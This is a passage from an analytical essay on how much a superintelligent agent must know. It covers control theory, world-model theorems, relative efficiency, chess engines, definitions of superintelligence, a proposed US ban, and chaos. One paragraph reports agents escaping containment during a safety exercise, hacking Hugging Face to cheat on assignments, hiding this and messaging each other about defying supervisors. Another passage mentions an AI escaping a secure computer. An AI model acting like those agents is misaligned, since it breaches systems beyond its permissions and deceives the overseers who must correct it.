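The counterexample stays within the limit on multiplying an agent's chances, since the password makes success 2⁵⁰ times as likely, as expected from 50 bits. But the average score is the chance of getting in multiplied by the value of what the lock protects, and that value has no limit. The burglar's 10 bits, for example, are the same whether the safe holds £5 or £5 million.

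The Touchette–Lloyd theorem avoids this because its blind baseline covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is already certain. A blind controller could get past the lock in that case, so the baseline includes whatever is behind the lock. But someone who wants a particular message from a machine with an unknown password can't choose the starting conditions, so a single-bit difference between two agents may matter enormously to them.

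One reader objected that passwords are artificial, and that if the world worked like a lock, there would be magic words that produced huge effects. Another commenter pointed to the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. Knowing which catalyst to use takes very few bits and has had huge effects. The reply was that this is knowledge of a law of nature, not of the current state of the world, and that people needed many experiments to find it. Discovery does take that work, but once someone has found a law, it is short enough to write down and works in every factory, so an agent can gain a great deal of control from knowledge that describes only a tiny part of the world.

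### Does a good controller contain a model?

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem measures knowledge of a system's state, such as whether a lamp is on, but not knowledge of what an action does, such as flipping the lamp's switch. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper on the same subject, leaves memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby tried to go further in 1970 with their *good regulator theorem*, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that the proof establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, so it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby treat this mapping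 from states to actions as the model.

However, the list of responses may contain the same response to every state. A controller that always presses the lamp's off switch regulates the lamp perfectly. By Conant and Ashby's standard it is also a model of the lamp, although nobody could learn from it whether the lamp was on. The theorem shows that good regulators can be simple, but this is hardly evidence that they understand anything.

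### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a theorem that couldn't be satisfied so easily. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can simply react to what it perceives without representing the world. Richens and colleagues concluded that an agent can't do without such a representation if it is good at a wide enough range of long tasks.

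People use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among them. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If a robot's push opens a certain door 30% of the time, its world model should put the probability of that push opening the door close to 0.3.

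They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and never acts at random. It can be given different goals, each made up of sub-goals to complete in order, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

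The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fraction δ, called its *failure rate*. If the best agent would achieve a goal 50% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, though the proof uses only a small set of them.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose the robot will push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. It can aim for the door to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of these. If each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice but only a 35% chance of opening more than three times. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. An observer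 who sees it switch there can infer that the chance per push is between about 26% and 36%. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are about equally likely, so the point at which it switches is less informative. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can still estimate each probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most:

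√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with P = 0.3, this gives the following maximum errors:

| Maximum goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves goals of depth 1,001 at a tenth of the best possible rate must have a model as accurate, by this measure, as that of a perfect agent that handles goals of depth 101.

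The agent can still be badly wrong about rare events. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion, the maximum error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability, so the agent may not know that the explosion is possible.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent has to know which action is best but not how good it is. A robot choosing between pushing a door and kicking it will push if pushing works 30% of the time and kicking 20%, and also if the figures are 90% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't learn anything about the size of any single probability from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind.

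They also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models the researchers recovered were still accurate on average. The errors fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans. An agent that looked up its responses in an enormous table would also satisfy the theorem. The result is still much stronger than the good regulator theorem, because a table that gave the same response to every goal would fail most of them.

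### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see the whole state, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could toss a coin between the two options every time, and its choices would then contain no information about a world model.

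With this extension, the theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door as many times as it needs to. Only its first decision, a bet on how often the door will open, requires any knowledge. The agent may then achieve its goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred to what the agent could observe, it wouldn't always need to know the underlying world, and a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

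This exposes a weakness in the original theorem too. The goals in the proof are close to questions about probabilities, so it isn't very surprising that an agent that does well at them knows the answers. The result would be more persuasive if it also held for the kinds of goals people give agents.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide some evidence that it does. They studied agents that learn how much reward to expect from each action in pursuit of each goal. Suppose an agent's only goal is to reach one square of a maze. Its estimates depend on distance to that square, so an observer can't use them to tell which of two equally distant squares an action leads to. Adding goals elsewhere in the maze removes the ambiguity.

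In a maze of four rooms, the researchers needed only one goal to recover an almost perfect model when moves had predictable results, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when it could be teleported. They also trained agents to move a simulated robot arm to four positions. The model they extracted was good enough to train new policies that made the arm reach particular speeds, which the original agents had never practised. Agents that performed better had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

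### Knowing only what matters

An agent with a single goal needs to know far less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment would learn from being told which policy earns the most reward there. With *n* states and *m* actions, the observer would learn exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits, whichever states carry the reward, as long as some carry more than others.

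An environment with *n* states and *m* actions has *m*ⁿ policies that always respond to the same state with the same action, and each is the best policy in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best rules out all but one part in *m*ⁿ of those environments. With 20 states and five actions, that gives about 46 bits of information. A full description of such an environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so knowing the best policy for one goal gives less than a fortieth of a bit per probability. The result covers only perfect policies without memory, and Harwood and colleagues don't yet know how much information a merely good policy contains.

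Real agents fall somewhere between having one goal and being good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent without memory will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some goals, if goals can be arbitrarily deep. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 500 independent sub-goals will complete the whole sequence less than 1% as often as a perfect agent.

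Lu and colleagues test an agent's knowledge one action at a time. For the actions an agent handles well, they derive tighter limits on the error in its model than Richens and colleagues did. In one comparison at a depth of 100, the maximum error was 0.67% instead of 5.31%. The agent's behaviour guarantees nothing about the rest of its model, which may be completely wrong.

They illustrated this in a maze of 625 squares with an agent that had explored only part of it. The agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly perfect route when both were in places where its model had passed their test, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper in places where its model had failed. A practical drawback of the test is that the examiner needs to know the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, to decide which parts of the model to trust.

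The agent in the maze had a mostly unreliable model but succeeded because its route avoided the parts of the maze that the model got wrong. With a wider range of goals, it would have had to cross more of the maze and know more about it. Broad competence therefore requires an approximately correct model of whatever affects the agent's goals, which is demanding but far short of omniscience. Even a perfect model of this kind contains only probabilities. A robot that knows a door opens 30% of the time still doesn't know whether it will open on the next push.

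## Being better than an observer without knowing everything

A robot that gives a door a 30% chance of opening can't tell whether the next push will work, but someone watching it may have no better estimate. Yudkowsky's *relative efficiency* compares an agent with such an observer, rather than with the truth or the best possible agent. An agent is relatively efficient if the observer can't predict its errors or improve on its plans. An agent may be efficient relative to a child but not to an expert, and at chess but not at cookery.

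### Errors that an observer can't predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped found, applies the standard separately to beliefs and to plans. Its example for beliefs is an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence can't know the exact number, so its estimate will be wrong. But an observer shouldn't be able to say in advance that the estimate will be 10% too high. If she has a good reason to expect that, the superintelligence can use the same reasoning to correct its estimate.

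If the agent estimates a quantity X as a, an observer who has heard the estimate should find that:

E(X − a) = 0

Here E is her average of the possible values of X, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. The agent's error may be very large, as long as she expects overestimates and underestimates to balance out. Suppose she would have guessed that a jar contains 1,000 sweets, and the agent estimates 1,300. She should now guess 1,300 too. If she guessed 1,150, halfway between the two, she would be expecting the agent's estimate to be 150 too high.

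This requires the agent to know things, but how much depends on the observer. The agent must be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as hers. Otherwise the truth would sometimes be among her hypotheses but not the agent's, and she would make better predictions. The agent also needs evidence as good as hers. If she has looked at a coin and then covered it with a cup, an agent that gives heads a 50% chance, however well it reasons, is making an error she can predict. Taken literally, efficiency relative to all of humanity would require knowing everybody's secrets, so the standard makes most sense for questions on which both sides have similar evidence.

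The closest familiar example is a stock market. Anyone who claims to predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of large American companies is almost certainly mistaken. Prices can be badly wrong, and they sometimes crash, but nobody can reliably say when. Even a long record of profits may not be evidence of skill. For example, a trader can earn a steady income by selling insurance against large price changes. If he makes £1 a month for 99 months and then loses £150 when a large change happens, he has lost £51 overall, despite more than eight years of profits.

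A reader of the Arbital page described playing a trading game against much better players. The reader might win a bet, since the market price might be wrong, but expected to lose money on average by betting. Logical induction formalises a similar idea.

The market analogy holds only for short-term prices in heavily traded markets, and prices are estimates rather than plans. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on setting up a market that would produce a thorium reactor design no critic could improve. Markets also correct errors in a way that a single mind does not. A trader who notices that a share is underpriced makes money by buying it, which raises the price, but nobody automatically profits from noticing a mistake in an AI's reasoning. Markets illustrate relative efficiency, but they are weak evidence that a capable AI would have it.

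Another reader tried to prove that a superintelligence must have it. The reader assumed that the AI never knowingly keeps a bias, and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than people do. If a person could predict one of those errors, the AI could predict it too, and would already have corrected it. The argument is valid, but the second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The first is also open to doubt, because an AI might have learned behaviour that doesn't make full use of what it could work out about itself.

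### Plans that an observer can't improve

An agent is relatively efficient at planning if its plan does at least as well as the best plan the observer can think of using only the options the agent has. Both plans are judged by the agent's own preferences.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and someone predicts that it will buy a factory and make a million paperclips. An observer notices that it could make two million by renting three factories for the same money. If the AI is efficient relative to her, she can conclude that it won't buy the factory, unless renting has a flaw or buying has an advantage that she has missed. The AI can be this reliable only if it can consider every useful strategy that she can. She still can't conclude that it will rent the three factories, since a third plan may be even better.

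Relative efficiency is different from optimisation power. A computer with no connection to the outside world might use its few options as well as anyone could and still achieve nothing.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing the paperclip maker as a time machine instead of a mind. The machine determines how many paperclips would result from each possible output, then produces the output that leads to the most. It has no feelings or intentions. Someone who imagines a mind may also imagine persuading it, perhaps by explaining that people are productive and that trading with them would be better than turning them into paperclips. Nobody would try to persuade a time machine, so they would ask instead which course actually leads to more paperclips.

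The time machine metaphor greatly exaggerates what the agent can do. A time machine could break a 4,096-bit encryption key at once by looking ahead to see which answer works. It would also always open the safe with 1,024 possible codes on the first attempt. A relatively efficient burglar with no information about the code would fail on the first attempt 1,023 times out of 1,024, and an equally uninformed observer couldn't suggest anything better. Arbital therefore recommends the metaphor for thinking about which policies an agent will choose, but warns against using it to judge how capable the agent is.

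The warning matters because two similar arguments about advanced AI depend on very different assumptions. One is that an AI won't follow a certain plan because people can already see a better one. This requires only relative efficiency. The other is that an AI will escape from a secure computer because some sequence of actions would get it out. This assumes that the AI will find any plan that works, including plans that no person could find. An agent that is merely better than its observers could still miss a plan that a time machine would find.

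### Predicting the win but not the moves

Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build something that played better than they did. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this situation after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a person with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

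But the programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves that led to it. The Arbital page uses a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, to show how odd this is. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random according to her probabilities. Her predictions for the next move are the same for both players, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

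She also reacts differently to surprises from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she gave a 1% chance, she should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably found something better than the moves she was considering. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she should expect to win sooner, because the random choice was probably a bad move.

Her expectations can't all be right. The probabilities of each move, given the moves before it, determine the probability of every complete game, and therefore the probability that each side wins. If she could do this calculation for all possible games, she would get the same answer for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, and would have to change some of her probabilities. She can hold both expectations only because the calculation is too long for her, so a logically omniscient observer could not hold both.

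When we can predict an outcome but not the steps leading to it, the usual explanation is that something is steering towards that outcome, as when Kasparov wins at chess or a friend drives to the airport. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that everyone knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though its bounces are hard to predict and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader answered that the pinball's path follows from the chances of its bouncing left or right at each point, whereas an onlooker can't predict Kasparov's win from her guesses about his individual moves and has to know that he is trying to win. A chess player can also sacrifice a queen to win later, but gravity, as a third reader observed, doesn't let water flow uphill a little in order to flow further downhill afterwards.

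A thermostat is a better counterexample. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people visit. The reader who proposed this example argued that all control systems work this way. That seems right, so predictable results with unpredictable steps are evidence of steering but not of unusual intelligence. The thermostat's owner could predict every switch if she knew the room's temperature from minute to minute, but knowing the position on the board doesn't enable her to predict Deep Blue's next move.

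An observer may not even need to know the goal. People who found an enormous alien machine containing superconducting cables might not know what the electricity was for. They could still infer that its builders were good engineers who wanted to carry electricity with little loss.

### Perfect play and stronger play

In noughts and crosses, an observer can learn the best play herself, so no opponent can surprise her by being better. Part of chess is now like this for computers. An *endgame table* lists the result of perfect play, for both sides, from every position with only a few pieces left. To build one, a computer works backwards:

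1. It finds every position that is already checkmate.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
3. It repeats the second step until it can't mark any more positions. The remaining ones are draws.

Complete tables cover the more than 400 trillion chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In one of these positions, the quickest forced win takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A program that looks up its moves in the tables never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, so it is in effect logically omniscient about this very small part of chess.

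With more pieces on the board, chess engines can search only part of the tree of possible games and must estimate the rest. They are much stronger than any person without being perfect. An engine from 1985 could lose to a fairly good amateur, and people could notice recurring flaws in its play, such as unnecessary queen moves. An ordinary player who looks for such flaws in a 2015 engine won't find any. If the engine makes a strange move, she should conclude that the move is good for a reason she has missed.

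The engine is therefore efficient relative to her. Arbital doesn't make this claim about humanity as a whole, since an expert with time to think may occasionally find a better move than the engine's. For example, engines have often misjudged *fortresses*, positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely behind a barrier. The engine counts the stronger side's extra pieces and reports a large advantage, while a good player can see that the stronger side will never break through. The player can predict the direction of the engine's error but would still lose a match to it.

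Perfect play doesn't guarantee relative efficiency either. Suppose a table lists two moves as draws, meaning that each leads to a draw against a perfect opponent. After the first, 19 of the opponent's 20 possible replies lose, and after the second, none do. If the opponent is a beginner who replies at random, the first move gives a 95% chance of reaching a winning position. A program that chooses between the two at random never makes a mistake by the table's standard. But if its goal is to win, an observer who knows the opponent is a beginner can improve on its plan by always choosing the first move.

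Chess ratings measure strength against other players, not distance from perfection. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's average score per game should be:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
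|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the stronger player in a 400-point mismatch draws, she scores 0.41 less than expected and loses rating points.

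The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Two beginners can be 400 points apart, and so can a grandmaster and an engine. A rating doesn't show how much better a player could become. If two engines draw every game they play with each other, their ratings will converge, whether they both play perfectly or both have the same blind spot. A single number also can't represent three players who beat one another in a circle, as rock, scissors and paper do. Ratings are therefore good evidence that an agent is better than others in its group, but they are no evidence that it is close to the best possible.

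### Does safety depend on being better in every way?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky gave relative efficiency too much importance. In the comments on Arbital's page, he wrote that very few arguments about superintelligence rely on it. An agent whose errors nobody can predict is roughly one smarter than people in every way, whereas most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. Christiano thought that when a system became better than people at everything, the only significant change would be in how hard it was for people to do anything useful, and that the safety problem and the economic value of AI would stay much the same. He concluded that relative efficiency was enough to produce many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them.

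He even thought that assuming an AI was smarter in every way made the safety problem *easier*. He didn't explain why, but one reason might be that an AI that understood people at least as well as anyone else did would not misunderstand their instructions. As a first step, he was willing to assume that an AI was efficient relative to an average college graduate.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent with enough cognitive power would very plausibly be relatively efficient, and that markets and game-playing programs are already understandable examples. The idea is also a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish when they can see a better way for it to get what it wants. But he conceded that relative efficiency is a very powerful property, and often a stronger assumption than is necessary to reach the conclusion.

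Yudkowsky added that an AI that is relatively efficient in no domain is irrelevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This conflicts with his account of chess engines, which beat every human without being relatively efficient compared with humanity as a whole. The remark is true only if the AI is compared with an ordinary player. He also imagined an AI that could invent advanced nanotechnology but whose designers had forbidden it to model human minds in detail. Such an AI would make predictable mistakes about people, but he thought its designers would still need to solve parts of the alignment problem.

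Recent events support Christiano. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing, but told one another in messages that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. An observer could easily have thought of a better way to keep the secret, but the agents still caused a serious safety problem. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

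Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about corporations. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes some people's argument that corporations might count as misaligned superintelligences that already exist, because they outperform individual people at many mental tasks and pursue profit, which isn't the same as the good of humanity.

Yudkowsky rejects this because outsiders can often see how a corporation could do better. When a company dismisses its chief executive, its share price commonly rises at once, because many investors had known for years that the executive was a mistake. The mistake continued because they couldn't make money by correcting it. The share price may have accurately valued a badly run company, in which case the market was relatively efficient even though the company wasn't. If companies always chose the best plan anyone could think of, a government could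 get the best nuclear power station anyone could imagine just by writing a suitable contract.

Christiano accepted that corporations might not meet this standard but thought this had little to do with why people make the comparison. He thought people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation instead of an idealised human, although neither picture is very good. He also expected many solutions to the AI alignment problem to work for organisations too, and would have taken seriously a good method designed for organisations. Yudkowsky's point seems correct about how capable corporations are, but it doesn't defeat the analogy, because an organisation can do harm by pursuing the wrong goals even while making plenty of obvious mistakes.

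AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* takes a middle position, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three types of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, a *collective* one combines many smaller minds, and a *quality* one thinks better. Corporations come closest to the collective type, but Bostrom reserved that term for systems far more powerful than any human group so far.

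### What superintelligence is compared with

Definitions of superintelligence all compare a machine with people, but they differ in which people. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with individuals, so the machine needn't outperform a university or a government. But it has to far surpass them at *every* intellectual activity, which is impossible if a person can already do some of them perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses.

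Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) avoids requiring omniscience by defining a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". The word "virtually" allows for exceptions, and "of interest" leaves open which domains matter. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book divides intelligence into prediction and steering. It describes a superintelligence as much more capable than any human at almost every problem of either kind, provided there is room to do substantially better than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) uses the phrase "more capable than any human", without specifying the margin or the range of tasks.

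Genewein and colleagues set the highest standard by comparing a superintelligence with large organisations of people. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in November 2026, sets the lowest. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* uses the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions". Such an agent could satisfy this definition by being better than experts at two things.

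| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any individual | All intellectual activities | Far better |
| Bostrom | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any individual | Almost all prediction and steering with room to improve | Much better |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large organisations | General cognitive ability | Better |
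| Hammond | Human experts | Several dimensions | Better |

None of these definitions requires omniscience or relative efficiency. A machine could greatly outperform people in virtually every domain and still make occasional errors that people could predict, as chess engines do. It is more plausible that relative efficiency implies superintelligence than the reverse. Arbital describes an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity, in every domain, as "almost surely superintelligent".

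The standard of comparison matters in practice when people can be imprisoned under a law that relies on it. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Their descriptions of what it would ban differ. Earlier that month, Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release from Sanders's office instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence", and systems that could overthrow human governments or that have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail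 violators*, the bill they introduced applies to a system that outperforms humans in *most* domains or tasks.

A machine exactly as good as people at everything would fall under the summary's definition but not under the one that Stan reports. In both definitions, "human" could mean a typical person, the best expert or a team. The choice could decide many cases, since a system may beat most people at a task that specialists still do better. Both also omit Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", so the bill's threshold is lower than his.

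The bill's second definition covers any system able to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). This is closer to Christiano's view, because a system might be dangerous enough to qualify while remaining worse than people at much else.

Another provision bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of these traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors have said today's models can automate such research. It concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are already developing. That follows if the sponsors are right about today's models, though they may intend this result.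 A system could have this research capacity without being better than people at anything else.

### Models that guess

A language model could be much better than most people at answering difficult questions and still make errors that an observer can predict, such as giving an answer when it lacks the information to support one.

How often a model guesses greatly affects how far a user can trust its answers. Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 60% of the others and admits ignorance on the rest, so 30 of its 80 answers are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on 10% of the others, so 5 of its 55 answers are wrong.

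A model, like a student, should guess in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. But it makes a predictable error when it presents its guesses as confidently as the things it knows. A user who knows how often the model guesses can predict this overconfidence and assign more accurate probabilities to its answers than its tone suggests. She can do this without knowing which answers are wrong, and even if she knows far less about the subject than the model does. By Yudkowsky's definition, the model isn't efficient relative to her.

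A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows more, since one that refused to answer anything would have a rate of zero. A model can avoid this kind of error without being omniscient, by behaving differently when it is likely to be wrong.

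## What no agent can predict

An agent would remain ignorant of some things however intelligent it became. It might need information that nobody could collect, or a calculation that no computer could finish. How much this matters depends on how close people already are to the best possible performance, and on whether the agent has to predict such things to get what it wants.

### A game of pinball

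A system is *chaotic* if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) uses a simplified game of pinball to work out how far ahead anyone could predict such a system. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board. The ball moves at a constant speed, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

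Imagine two possible paths for the ball that start side by side, a tiny distance d apart, and point in the same direction. They meet the first disk at slightly different places, and because the disk is curved, its edge faces a slightly different way at each. The difference is an angle of at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. Bouncing doubles it, so the paths move apart at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the distance L to the next disk, the gap between them is at least:

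d × 2L/R = d × (2 × 5)/2 = 5d

The gap therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Starting from the width of an atom, it grows like this:

| Bounces | Gap between the paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces, the gap between the two paths is wider than a disk's radius, so if one path leads to the centre of a disk, the other misses that disk completely. The player lacks a precise enough starting position, and thinking harder doesn't help because the geometry of each bounce is simple.

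Heninger argues that nobody could place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. But the principle restricts heavy objects much less, and for an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre per second it would allow a position about ten million times more precise than an atom's width. The error grows about fivefold with each bounce, and ten million is about 5¹⁰, so the extra precision would make it possible to predict only about ten more bounces.

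The same formula applies to any chaotic system:

time until prediction fails = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the initial uncertainty, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the precision by a given factor extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and one a million times more precise can predict fewer than nine more.

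Errors grow at very different rates in different systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that they grow about 2.7-fold in less than a second in chaotic networks of neurons, but probably take more than 100,000 years to grow that much in the slow churning of the Earth's mantle, so chaos in the mantle doesn't hinder planning for the next century.

*Superintelligence is not omniscience* presents chaos as an answer to Laplace. Even if exact knowledge of the present would be enough to predict the whole future, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present state isn't enough to predict its future even approximately. It may still be enough to give reliable statistics. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next spring, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in April. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also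 change unpredictably.

Mathematics limits prediction even for an agent with perfect information. No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce an answer. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of what the method predicted. Other questions can be answered in principle but take far too long. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to find perfect play in a version of chess on an n by n board grows exponentially with n. Both results apply to methods that must work in every case, so an agent may still be able to answer the particular question it faces.

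### How much room is there above people?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would greatly outperform people at nearly everything. A task can leave little room to outperform people because it is so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that nothing could do it well. AI Impacts gives noughts and crosses as an example of the easy kind and predicting a pinball's path as one of the hard kind. Chess is in between, with plenty of room above the best human players.

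Heninger and Johnson conclude that performance has a low limit in some areas people care about, even with unlimited intelligence, while many other tasks leave ample room for improvement. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably impossible to predict. AI Impacts argues that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI therefore couldn't test its words on a perfect simulation of the listener, which might make people harder to manipulate.

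This is a good argument against precise, long-term control of a person's every action, but a much weaker one about persuasion in general. Salespeople and con artists do well without simulating anyone's brain, because they know what usually works.

Barak and Edelman apply a similar idea to planning in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the larger the errors, until the best forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Elaborate methods are wasted on very easy questions and on hopeless ones. They help most in what the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, calls the "Goldilocks zone" between the two.

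Barak and Edelman infer that AI will have a large advantage in work that people can evaluate as soon as it is finished, such as designing a bridge, and a small one in setting strategy for years ahead. They imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The human executive can ask an adviser to explain why a decision should raise revenue or market share. To do much better, the AI executive would need strategies too complicated to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous tree of possible replies. They argue that such strategies rarely help in an unpredictable world.

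Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army, scored on a scale with an average of about 5. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, although they earned three times as much as the doctors, and mayors averaged 6.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores.

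The Swedish figures don't support the theory very well. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest, even though a large company presumably involves more people and longer plans. AI Impacts adds that companies may choose a slightly less intelligent executive who has more charisma. It also points out that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is difficult. Extra intelligence brings smaller gains in such a system, but the gains don't have to be close to zero. AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

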